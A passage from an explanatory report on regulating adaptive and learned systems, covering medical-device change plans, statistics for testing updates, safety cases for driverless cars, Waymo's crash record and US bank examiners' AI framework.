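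Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act is similar. A high-risk AI system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

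| | US law and FDA guidance | IMDRF guidance | AI Act, Article 43(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Statute, with non-binding guidance on content | None of its own | Binding EU law |
| Systems covered | Medical devices; the guidance covers those that use AI | Medical device software | High-risk AI systems that keep learning after release |
| Who reviews the plan | The FDA | The national regulator, if it accepts plans | Whoever carries out the first assessment, which for many uses is the provider itself |
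| Required tests | Set out in a detailed protocol | Set out in a change plan | No particular protocol |
| Learning in service | Eligible, but considered case by case | Eligible, where national law allows | The case the sentence was written for |

Article 43(4) is the most permissive of the three towards adaptive systems and gives the least detail on how to test them. A provider that assesses its own system could write a very broad list of predetermined changes and release the system without anyone outside the company reading the list. This is less of a problem for medical devices, because a notified body examines most of them. But the exemption applies only to assessment under the AI Act. The device regulation has its own rule on significant changes, so an update could be exempt under the AI Act and still need a new review under the device regulation. The European Commission's proposal to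 add PCCPs to the device regulation would reduce that mismatch.

### How many patients an update test needs

A plan's value depends on the test each update has to pass. Suppose the stroke program's plan requires the maker to show that sensitivity is above 85%. The maker believes the retrained model's true sensitivity is 90% and wants an 80% chance of passing if that is right. The test should have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing a model whose true sensitivity is 85%.

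A standard formula gives the number of stroke cases the test needs:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)]² ≈ 363

The 1.96 comes from the 2.5% error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of passing. To pass, the model would have to detect about 322 of the 363 strokes, or 88.7%. A score of 86% is not enough, because a model with a true sensitivity of 85% could easily reach it by luck.

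The number of stroke cases needed depends heavily on the size of the improvement. If the true sensitivity is 88% instead of 90%, the maker needs about 1,050 cases for the same chance of passing. Fibresolve's test set had 83 positive cases, which helps explain the wide margin in its plan.

All 363 cases must be patients with the disease, so the maker has to collect data on many more patients than that. In the Michigan study of Epic's model, sepsis developed in about 7% of hospital stays. At that rate, collecting 363 cases would take about 5,200 stays, or around six weeks at Michigan's large hospital system. A hospital a tenth of the size would need more than a year. A plan that lets each hospital's model adapt separately is therefore hard to support with local evidence, unless the hospital is very large.

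Repeated updates create another difficulty. If a maker submits ten inadequate models to ten independent tests, each with a 2.5% chance of passing one, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is:

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

With 40 tests, it is about 64%. The stroke program described earlier changed its weights 40 times a day, so if it had to pass such a test after every change, the error rate for a single test would greatly understate the chance of at least one error that day.

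The maker can compensate by making each test stricter. If it divides the 2.5% equally among ten tests, each has a 0.25% chance of error and the total stays below 2.5%. Each test would then need about 630 stroke cases instead of 363, and the maker would have to know in advance how many updates it would test. Reusing one set of patients saves money, but then the ten results are not independent, and the developers may learn how to pass that test.

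The FDA's 2024 text calls for a statistical test for each planned modification but sets no limit on the chance of a wrong acceptance across a series of updates. This omission is minor for a device that its maker updates once a year but serious for one that updates itself every night.

### Decline through small steps

A series of updates can also make a device worse even if every update passes its test. Under many plans, including Fibresolve's, the maker tests whether a new version is non-inferior, meaning no worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. A margin is necessary because no finite test can prove that two models perform identically. But if the maker always compares each new version with the one before it, the permitted losses can add up.

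Suppose the margin is 5 points, the stroke program starts with a sensitivity of 90%, and every update loses 1 point.

| Update | Sensitivity | Loss since the last version | Loss since the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 3 | 87% | 1 point | 3 points |
| 5 | 85% | 1 point | 5 points |
| 10 | 80% | 1 point | 10 points |

A large enough test against the previous version would usually accept all ten updates, because each loss is well within the margin. A test against the original would almost certainly stop the series by the fifth update. Drug researchers have the same problem when they compare each new drug with the most recent one, and call the gradual decline "bio-creep".

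In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) noted that the FDA's discussion paper relied on a protocol for approving changes but did not say how one should work. They assumed a hypothetical manufacturer that can propose any modification, including harmful ones, because drug companies have sometimes changed products to extend a patent or to make comparison harder for competitors. To guard against harmful changes, a fixed policy tests each proposal on newly collected patient data and decides whether to approve it.

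In their framework, an update is acceptable if it is better than the reference model on at least one measure and not worse by more than the margin on any other. A series of acceptable updates can still make the model worse on every measure if each is compared with the one before. Suppose the margin is 5 points and the model has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. An update to 91% and 76% is acceptable because it gains sensitivity and loses only 4 points of specificity. A further update to 87% and 77% is acceptable compared with that one because it gains specificity and loses only 4 points of sensitivity. The model is then 3 points worse than the original on both measures.

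Feng and colleagues simulated two simple policies, one that compares every proposal with the original model and one that compares it with the currently approved version. Both use the same error rate for each test, however many tests there have been. Comparing with the original limits how far performance can fall, but also lets a maker discard earlier improvements. For example, if an update raised sensitivity from 90% to 95%, a later one that lowered it to 88% could still pass. Comparing with the current version preserves recent gains better but allows the gradual decline in the table.

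They then designed two policies that control errors over the whole series. One limits the expected number of bad approvals, and the other limits bad approvals as a proportion. Both combine three methods from clinical trial statistics and related fields:

- *Alpha-investing* gives the policy a budget of permitted error, which it spends on each test and partly earns back when it approves an update.
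- *Group-sequential testing* lets it look at the data several times as they accumulate, with stricter thresholds to allow for the extra looks.
- *Gate-keeping* makes a proposal pass its comparisons in a set order, so that failing one ends the process.

In the simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under policies with no guarantee on the overall error rate. The two new policies kept it under control and still approved most of the useful updates. This is encouraging because a regulator does not have to choose between freezing a model and accepting that it may slowly get worse. The FDA later advised testing each version against both the original and the previous one, which deals with the simplest form of the problem but does not control errors over a series of updates.

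The guarantee holds only if the patients and the data source stay the same, but a maker often wants to update a model because they have changed. Feng and colleagues point out that adding information from patient records is particularly risky, since what hospitals record, and how completely, changes over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that the earlier methods control the error rate only when the data come from one unchanging distribution, and argues for approval methods that work when it shifts. For a frozen model with yearly updates, the maker can collect a new test set each time and check whether the patients have changed. A system that updates itself would have to do this automatically, and also detect when its test data were out of date.

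### Changes nobody foresaw

A plan cannot cover open-ended learning, however good the maker's procedures are, because the FDA cannot judge whether an update will be safe if the maker states only that the model will adapt as needed. Adaptive systems with narrow limits, like the heart monitor with a bounded alarm threshold, are the most likely to qualify.

Changes in a system's surroundings can also make the planned test misleading. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose sharply although nobody had changed the model. If Epic had had an authorised plan for retraining on recent patients, the retraining might have complied with it. But a test set collected in 2019 would have contained no COVID-19 patients, so the new version could have passed without anyone knowing how it performed on them.

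Medical definitions change as well. After Imvaria's original study, specialists revised the guidelines for diagnosing IPF without surgery and broadened the range of scans that can support the diagnosis. If a future revision changed which patients count as having the disease, Imvaria might need a new reference standard. The FDA's ventilator example suggests that the company would then have to submit a new application, even if its plan already covered retraining on new data.

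Models supplied by another company are even harder to plan for. A device maker that builds on a commercial language model may know that the supplier will replace the model within a year, but not what the replacement will be like. The maker can specify tests that any replacement must pass, but it cannot describe the change as precisely as the FDA asks, and tests designed for the old model may miss the new one's faults.

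The maker can ask the FDA to amend the plan, but an amendment generally needs a new submission. The IMDRF says some countries may allow minor changes to a plan without one. While waiting for the FDA, the maker can keep the current version, withdraw the device, or go back to an earlier version. The FDA asks makers whether they have a plan for going back. Going back works well if an update caused the problem, but if the patients have changed, the earlier version will probably fit them no better.

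## Safety cases and evidence from operation

A change plan works for changes that the maker can list in advance. A company that builds driverless cars cannot list every street scene its cars will meet, and it may retrain their networks many times. Regulators of automated driving have therefore turned to the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The maker may use any technique, including a neural network, but must convince a critical reader that the result is safe.

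Safety cases predate machine learning. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore platforms to write a safety case and have the regulator accept it.

### The parts of a safety case

For the factory's press camera, a very short safety case might look like this.

| Part | For the press camera |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this factory, the risk that the press injures someone the camera missed is tolerable |
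| Argument | The network rarely misses people, the press stops when the network is unsure, and a pressure mat detects anyone who gets close |
| Evidence | Test results on pictures from this factory, a log of stops, and the mat's certificate |
| Assumptions | Workers wear overalls like those in the training pictures, and nobody moves the lights |
| Independent assessment | An engineer from outside the company looks for holes in the argument and asks for tests the maker did not run |

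A neural network does badly under the technique lists in IEC 61508 because its design is not traceable. In a safety case, the maker has to compensate with other evidence. In this example, the pressure mat might provide most of that evidence. If the maker has no mat and only a modest set of test pictures, the assessor should reject the argument.

A safety case remains useful after release because its assumptions are written down. When the factory orders new overalls, the maker can look up which claims depended on the old ones and retest those claims. A certificate based on a list of techniques would still look valid after the change.

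### UL 4600

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, requires a safety case for the whole product. Its third edition, which added self-driving trucks, came out in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard allows learned components, and UL's *Intent and key principles* includes the reliability of the hardware and software needed for machine learning among its subjects.

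The standard lists many topics, called prompts, that a safety case has to address. GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* reproduces part of the scope clause, which describes the requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient", and design teams are expected to add their own topics. The standard has no pass/fail criteria for safety and no benchmarks for road testing, according to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*. It also offers no guidance on human supervision of a self-driving vehicle and leaves most of information security to other documents.

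Braband and Schäbe complained that a draft of the first edition of ANSI/UL 4600 told developers what to argue but not how. That description is still fair. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* confirms that the standard gives criteria for assessing a safety case without prescribing its form. A team with a learned pedestrian detector has to argue that its training data are adequate, but the standard does not specify how many pictures of wheelchair users would be enough. Two companies could therefore both conform while requiring very different amounts of evidence.

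### Indicators that can refute a claim

UL 4600 deals with part of this problem by requiring safety performance indicators, which are safety measurements the company keeps taking once the vehicle is on the road. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of collisions, from leading ones, such as how often one type of sensor fails to detect a pedestrian. It warns that companies tend to include measures that have little to do with safety, such as ride smoothness.

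An indicator is most useful when the company ties it to a particular claim and sets a threshold in advance. Suppose the safety case claims that the camera network misses no more than one pedestrian in 1,000, which is acceptable because lidar and radar detect nearly all the pedestrians it misses. In the first cold week of winter, the cars encounter 3,000 pedestrians and the camera network misses nine. If the claim were true, we would expect at most about three misses, and nine or more would occur by chance in only about one such week in 260. Nobody has been hurt, but the claim is very probably false, and the company has to find out why the network missed so many pedestrians, perhaps because of heavy coats, and repair the argument.

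The company knows about those nine people only because the lidar detected them. The count would omit any pedestrian whom every sensor missed, so this indicator does not capture the most dangerous failures.

Choosing leading indicators that predict harm is also difficult. In October 2026, the European Commission presented UN regulators with research that tested several indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Those are good results, but the crashes came from a study of human drivers, and a learned system may keep a safe distance from the car ahead and still fail to recognise a person on the ground.

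### The United Nations regulations

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle regulation adopted two texts on fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global rules for such systems. There are two texts because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

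Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified member countries that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. The global regulation takes effect in a country only when that country adopts it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that decides it cannot do so must tell the forum why.

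Both texts require a maker to have a system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, test the driving system by credible methods, submit a safety case and report on performance after release. A Japanese official who helped to lead the work told the forum that the rules rely on these elements more than on strict pass/fail tests (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Under draft guidance, this driver is a general concept, and each maker should explain how it applied the concept. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, objected that a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria that a regulator can check.

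A British paper from September found that Regulation No. 185 does not specify how to assess some of its requirements. That is a serious flaw in a system that depends on assessment, but later amendments could correct it.

### Learning in use under the UN rules

The regulations do not exclude learned systems, and the forum has told the group that will amend them to keep its proposals technology-neutral. However, according to a paper on AI for the same UN forum, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated vehicle safety systems do not train themselves in the field. If a maker retrains a model, the new version needs fresh verification, validation and assessment before a controlled software update. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a session that year in which regulators in the forum already considered a new version of approved AI software to be subject to approval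 itself.

The group's list for the next phase includes three related subjects: how large a system update can be before it triggers further steps, how software may adapt its own parameters, and "end-to-end" systems, in which one model does the whole driving task. Japan has told the group that such a model's decisions are hard to interpret and reproduce, which complicates crash investigations. A safety case can normally make separate claims about perception and planning, each with its own evidence. With an end-to-end model, the maker may be able to make only one very broad claim, supported mostly by driving results.

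Drafts on these subjects are due by January 2029. Meanwhile, the Netherlands has proposed that regulators audit how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and control of changes, instead of reapproving the system after each model update. This resembles a medical change plan, except that the regulator would approve an organisation instead of a list of changes. It would save a lot of work, but it would also let a well-run company release a bad model before anyone outside the company had seen it.

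### European, British and other national rules

The EU has had a regulation of this type since August 2022, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of driving systems in fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must have a safety management system, show that they have dealt with the relevant traffic scenarios and hazards, and report data from vehicles in use to the approval authority. The EU amended the regulation in 2026, partly to redefine automated valet parking.

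The EU text suggests an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which is one per 250 million miles at an average of 25 mph. Manufacturers may justify a different measure. The UN rules give no numerical target and use a hypothetical driver as the benchmark instead.

More prescriptive European rules can exclude learned systems without mentioning them. A driver-assistance rule may set fixed limits on how a car steers and require repeated tests against them, but an end-to-end model may not behave identically from one test to the next. Its maker then has to apply for an exemption that EU law provides for new technology. A safety case avoids this problem because the maker can propose tests that suit the system.

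Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher aim than the UN text. The government must write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall. Every authorised vehicle needs a company that takes legal responsibility for how it drives. That company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information the regulator needs, and senior managers can be personally liable. Cruise's incomplete crash reports show why such a rule matters. The Act leaves the detailed evidence requirements to regulations. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, had recommended that companies submit a safety case. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole system in effect in the second half of 2027.

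On 30 July 2026, China published a mandatory standard for automated driving that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. The Chinese delegate told the UN forum that China had built on the global draft and added more detailed provisions. The United States has so far taken a voluntary approach. In July, NHTSA asked for comments, due by July 2027, on new voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases.

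### How many miles show that a car is safe

The most persuasive evidence in a safety case would be a long record of driving without deaths, but deaths are rare. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a driverless fleet had that same rate, the chance of it covering *n* hundred million miles without a death would be

e^(−1.09 × n)

Saying with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than the average driver requires this chance to fall to 5%. That happens when 1.09 × *n* reaches 3.0, so *n* is about 2.75, or 275 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, who published this calculation in 2016, worked out that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

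The requirement grows with every death.

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

The EU's indicative target is harder to demonstrate, requiring about 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. No company could collect that much evidence before launch, so the initial safety case has to rest on simulation, track tests and supervised driving, and mileage could confirm it only later.

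The calculation also assumes that neither the roads nor the driver changes. The American average includes drunk drivers and fast rural roads, so a robotaxi that keeps to city streets could match it while driving less safely than a careful human would on those streets.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has by far the most published driverless mileage. It reports on its safety page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, just under RAND's figure of 275 million. But RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding driver fatally hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so by its own method it needs far more than 275 million miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

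There is already plenty of evidence on injuries. The newest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

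| | Kusano and colleagues | IIHS | Waymo's safety page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Human baseline | Police-reported crashes in Waymo's cities | Human drivers in the same places and years | Police-reported crashes, adjusted for where Waymo drives |
| All police-reportable crashes | Not the main outcome | 68% fewer | Not the main outcome |
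| Injury crashes | 92% fewer with injured pedestrians; 96% fewer at junctions | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 85% fewer | Not reported separately | 95% fewer |

Crash rates for automated and human drivers are hard to compare because companies have had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while roughly half of all human crashes never reach the police. The IIHS researchers therefore reviewed 736 reported crashes and judged that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary person to report. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with nobody driving, 68% fewer than the roughly 200 expected at the human rate. Judging borderline cases differently would change the 68%, but only a very different judgement would remove the advantage.

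Waymo adjusts in the other direction by raising the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Even without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, compared with 82% with it.

Other limits matter more. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and the improvement varies with the type of crash, from 96% at junctions to 48% in front-to-rear collisions. IIHS found only a 35% reduction in San Francisco and a 4% increase in Austin, where it had little data. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, which is why Consumer Reports wants regulators to require mileage figures.

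On this evidence, Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers would have on similar streets. An independent body using a different method reached nearly the same injury figure as the company. This evidence is of little use for judging the safety of other makers' cars.

### How much of the record survives a retraining

These totals combine many versions of Waymo's software. Between the end of January 2025 and June 2026, the fleet drove about 215 million miles, or 12.6 million a month. If Waymo released a retrained model every month and a regulator treated each one as a new driver, a month without a death would show only that that model's death rate was below about 24 per 100 million miles, 22 times the human average.

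The picture is much better for less severe outcomes, because they happen more often. The table uses Waymo's human benchmarks for everything except deaths.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to show the rate is no worse | Time at 12.6 million miles a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 22 months |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 5 weeks |
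| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 4 to 5 days |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 2 days |

A real fleet will have some injury crashes and so need somewhat more time. A company of Waymo's size could still tell within weeks whether a new model had become dangerous in common situations, but a company with 50 cars could not. Even Waymo's injury figures would not show it if a model improved at junctions but got worse at something very rare. The flaw behind Cruise's San Francisco crash was so rare, by the company's own estimate, that a model with such a flaw could easily leave service before the flaw appeared.

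Some of the old evidence carries over. The brakes and sensors have not changed, and the maker can replay recorded situations, including every past crash, to check how the new model handles them. Earlier releases also provide evidence about the release process, because if every model that passed the company's tests went on to drive well, the tests are probably good. But seventeen good releases in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about one release in six is bad. Showing that fewer than one in twenty is bad would take 59. Testing many updates also raises the chance of accepting a bad one by luck, as it does for medical devices.

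An adaptive fleet has the least operating evidence to carry over from one version to the next. If all of Waymo's cars updated one shared model every night, each version would drive about 420,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have between one and two injury crashes. If each car learned separately, no version would have a meaningful record. A safety case for such a system would have to show that learning could not take it outside tested limits.

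### The AI Airlock

Companies can also collect operating evidence by trying a system under a regulator's supervision before general release. Britain's medical regulator, the MHRA, started such a programme, the AI Airlock, in 2024. Its pilot included a Philips tool that uses generative AI to help write radiology reports, software from Lenus Health that predicts which patients with chronic lung disease will become seriously ill, and a service from Newton's Tree that monitors how other companies' AI performs in hospitals. A second group of products followed in 2025.

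Companies in the Airlock work with the regulator, the health service and the bodies that certify devices to find out where existing rules do not fit and what evidence might satisfy them. Taking part does not amount to approval. The regulator can learn from the trials what a good safety argument for a language model would need, such as a way to count invented findings in a radiology report. The trials are far too small to show that patients are safer, and were not designed to do so. The lessons have not yet become settled rules. In October 2026, officials from the MHRA and the FDA were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

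### When a safety case fails

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people involved had missed an opportunity to discover the design flaws that caused the fire. They assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly.

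MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety cases invite this kind of failure. She says people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that they should try to prove it unsafe instead. Supporters have partly accepted the point. Some now require authors to record the doubts that could defeat each claim and explain how they resolved them. Setting thresholds in advance also helps, because an engineer who has written down that nine misses would refute the claim will find it harder to explain them away. However, neither remedy works if the company controls what counts as a miss.

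The assessor's independence is the harder problem, since the maker often chooses and pays the assessor and may be the only party with the data. Consumer Reports warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". This danger is greatest in the United States, where no authority approves a car before sale. Under Regulation No. 185, an approval authority reviews the case and can run its own tests, but it will need staff who understand neural networks. The authority's job could become harder if several companies divide the work. Britain has raised the possibility of letting a supplier seek approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle, which would avoid repeating the same assessment for each model of car. According to the British paper, a supplier might then withhold information, and legal responsibility could become unclear.

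Operating evidence also arrives late, and some of it consists of deaths and injuries. Leading indicators shorten the delay, and a gradual release limits how many people a bad version can reach. But regulators need data to monitor a fleet as it grows. IIHS found Waymo's cars safer than human drivers, but concluded that the American reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

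There is little research on whether safety cases reduce accidents. In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues examined three published safety arguments and found faulty reasoning in all of them. In a 2017 study for NASA, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill examined what it would mean for the method to work, drawing mainly on practitioners' experience rather than measured accident rates. Waymo's record is also inconclusive. The company says it uses a safety case to decide when its cars are ready, but it also has expensive sensors, years of supervised testing and a strong commercial reason to avoid a crash like Cruise's. Nobody has compared it with a similar company that didn't use a safety case.

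## Scrutiny set by consequence and autonomy

A company can use a learned system if it justifies doing so in a safety case, but writing and reviewing one takes a lot of work, most of which would be wasted on a program that edits internal emails. Some regulators now include learned systems in their rules and vary the burden according to how much harm a mistake could do and how much the system does without human involvement.

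### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, is a framework for examiners who review how national banks use AI. The agency called it the first guidance of its kind, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). According to a footnote in the framework, the model risk guidance from April still applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out.

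The title is misleading because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology, so the term includes a program that copies figures from payslips. The OCC took the term from an executive order issued in the autumn.

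The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components, such as privacy, testing and vendor risk, into six pillars. The examples in the table apply them to the rule-based agent from the discussion of bank guidance. That agent pays an invoice if the amount matches an order and a manager has approved the supplier.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may carry out | It may pay approved suppliers but not add new ones |
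| Risk | What follows if an output or action is wrong | How much could reach the wrong account before anyone notices |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | A spending limit, with human approval above it |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named manager in the accounts department |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from a failure | A way to stop the agent and pay urgent invoices by hand |
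| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Regular tests with fake invoices |

Some of this addresses gaps in the April guidance. No federal guidance had described when the bank whose language model reads payslips should retest it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the new text. A bank may assess each use before release and again after a material change, and may adapt its validation to a model that its supplier updates continuously or that gives varying answers to the same question. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. The resilience component also covers agents the bank did not build, such as a customer's own AI assistant that logs in and moves money.

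### A simple agent and a sophisticated model

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse increase. A bank may classify a use by those consequences, the "transfer of agency" (how much the bank lets the system decide and do) and the degree of human oversight. The system's technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

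For example, suppose the drafting model produces 400 documents a day and 5% of them contain a mistake. Staff catch nine in ten of these, so about two a day get through, and most of those cause only a little lost time or embarrassment. The invoice agent handles 2,000 invoices a day and can go for months without an error. Then a fraudster gets into the supplier records and changes the account number of a supplier that sends 40 invoices a day, averaging $5,000 each. Every invoice matches an order, and a manager approved the supplier years ago, so the agent follows its rules correctly and pays the fraudster $200,000 by evening.

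An examiner who focused on the technology would spend most of the visit on the drafting model, because it is harder to explain than the agent and is wrong far more often. Under the OCC's approach, the examiner would focus on the agent, which neither the "model" definition nor the AI footnote in the April guidance brought into scope.

The same example shows how human oversight can fail to reduce the risk. The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. If a clerk spent one minute approving each of the 2,000 invoices, the work would take more than 33 hours a day and require over four full-time staff. The bank could instead require approval only for payments above $25,000, but each fraudulent payment is far below that. A daily limit of $50,000 for each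 supplier would stop the agent after ten invoices and cut the loss by three-quarters, even if nobody on the staff understood how the fraud happened.

A system's position can also change while its design stays the same. If the bank connects the drafting model to its email system and lets it send replies to customers, the weights don't change, but the bank has given the model some agency and removed the reader who caught most of the mistakes. The usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469 work similarly, but the OCC's approach can also distinguish an agent with one permitted action from one with hundreds.

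### Guidance that sets no expectations

The OCC states that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks and contains no enforceable standards. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks are not expected to use it to assess their own systems. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it. Nearly every point in the Morrison Foerster summary is about what a bank "may" or "could" do.

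OCC regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that carries federal regulations, bar examiners from issuing a matter requiring attention (MRA) over "non-compliance" with guidance of this kind. Examiners may still cite guidance as an example of sound practice when they criticise something else. If the invoice agent had no spending limit, an examiner could not issue an MRA merely because the bank had ignored the control pillar. The missing limit would have to meet the usual test for an MRA, and a loss of $200,000 would not be material at most national banks. If it did meet the test, the examiner could cite the framework as an example of good control.

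The framework may have more influence than this suggests. Schroeder notes that banks typically comply closely with guidance of this kind, and a bank that knows which questions its examiner will ask has good reason to prepare answers. When asking for time to test a language model, the head of validation could previously cite only the bank's own policy, but can now cite a federal document too. A colleague who wants to launch next week can still reply that the document imposes no requirements on the bank.

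The framework was a month old in early December, so there has been little time to test it. Outsiders may not learn how well it works, because US bank examination reports are confidential. The OCC intends to update the text regularly as the technology and its examiners' understanding change. Regular updates avoid the problem with IEC 61508, whose wording on AI still describes technology that is no longer current, but a bank that designs its controls around one version may find that the next examiner uses a different one.

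### The state examiners' guide

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors had published a guide on the same subject seven weeks earlier, in September. Pape reported that it also uses risk tiers and adds questions to ask and documents to request. The guide covers generative AI that remains outside the federal model guidance, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

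The two documents are meant for different kinds of institution. The OCC supervises national banks, including most of the largest. The states supervise many small banks, as well as companies that are not banks, such as mortgage lenders and money transfer firms. In November, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reported that the states were making AI oversight part of routine supervision for both state-supervised banks and these other companies.

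A list of documents is probably more useful to a small bank. The bank's compliance officer, possibly its only one, can collect the listed papers before the examiner arrives. With sixteen components of considerations, the officer must decide what would count as an answer. But a bank given a list may prepare the papers and do little else. A complete inventory of AI tools would not have stopped the fraudulent payments unless somebody had also thought about the agent's spending limit.

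The state guide does not bind banks either, since examiners "may" use its questions. It has been available for less than three months, and each state agency runs its own examinations, so some banks may encounter it well before similar banks in other states.

### Generative AI in medical devices

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It is less developed than either bank document, because the FDA is only seeking views and the paper binds neither the agency nor device makers. Its subjects include competency assessment, monitoring after release, and files on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build more specialised products on.

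A maker can test a stroke detector by running it on a few hundred scans and counting the strokes it finds, because the task is the same for every scan. An assistant that answers nurses' questions about medicines may receive a question that nobody has asked before. Its maker cannot list every possible question, but can assess the assistant's competency by testing the abilities that the job requires. These might include calculating a dose by weight, noticing that the nurse has not given a weight, and refusing a question outside the assistant's purpose. It is difficult to show that success on the test questions carries over to other questions. People who pass a calculation test rarely forget how to multiply when the wording changes, but a language model's performance can depend on the wording in ways that its maker did not expect.

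Testing before release also misses rare errors. If reviewers check 300 radiology reports written by a model and find no invented findings, they can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. A hospital that produces 500 reports a day could then have about five with invented findings every day. Monitoring can reveal these errors only if somebody compares reports with scans after the model is in use, but a radiologist who rechecks every report saves no time. The hospital would probably have to check a sample that includes a larger share of the reports that lead directly to treatment.

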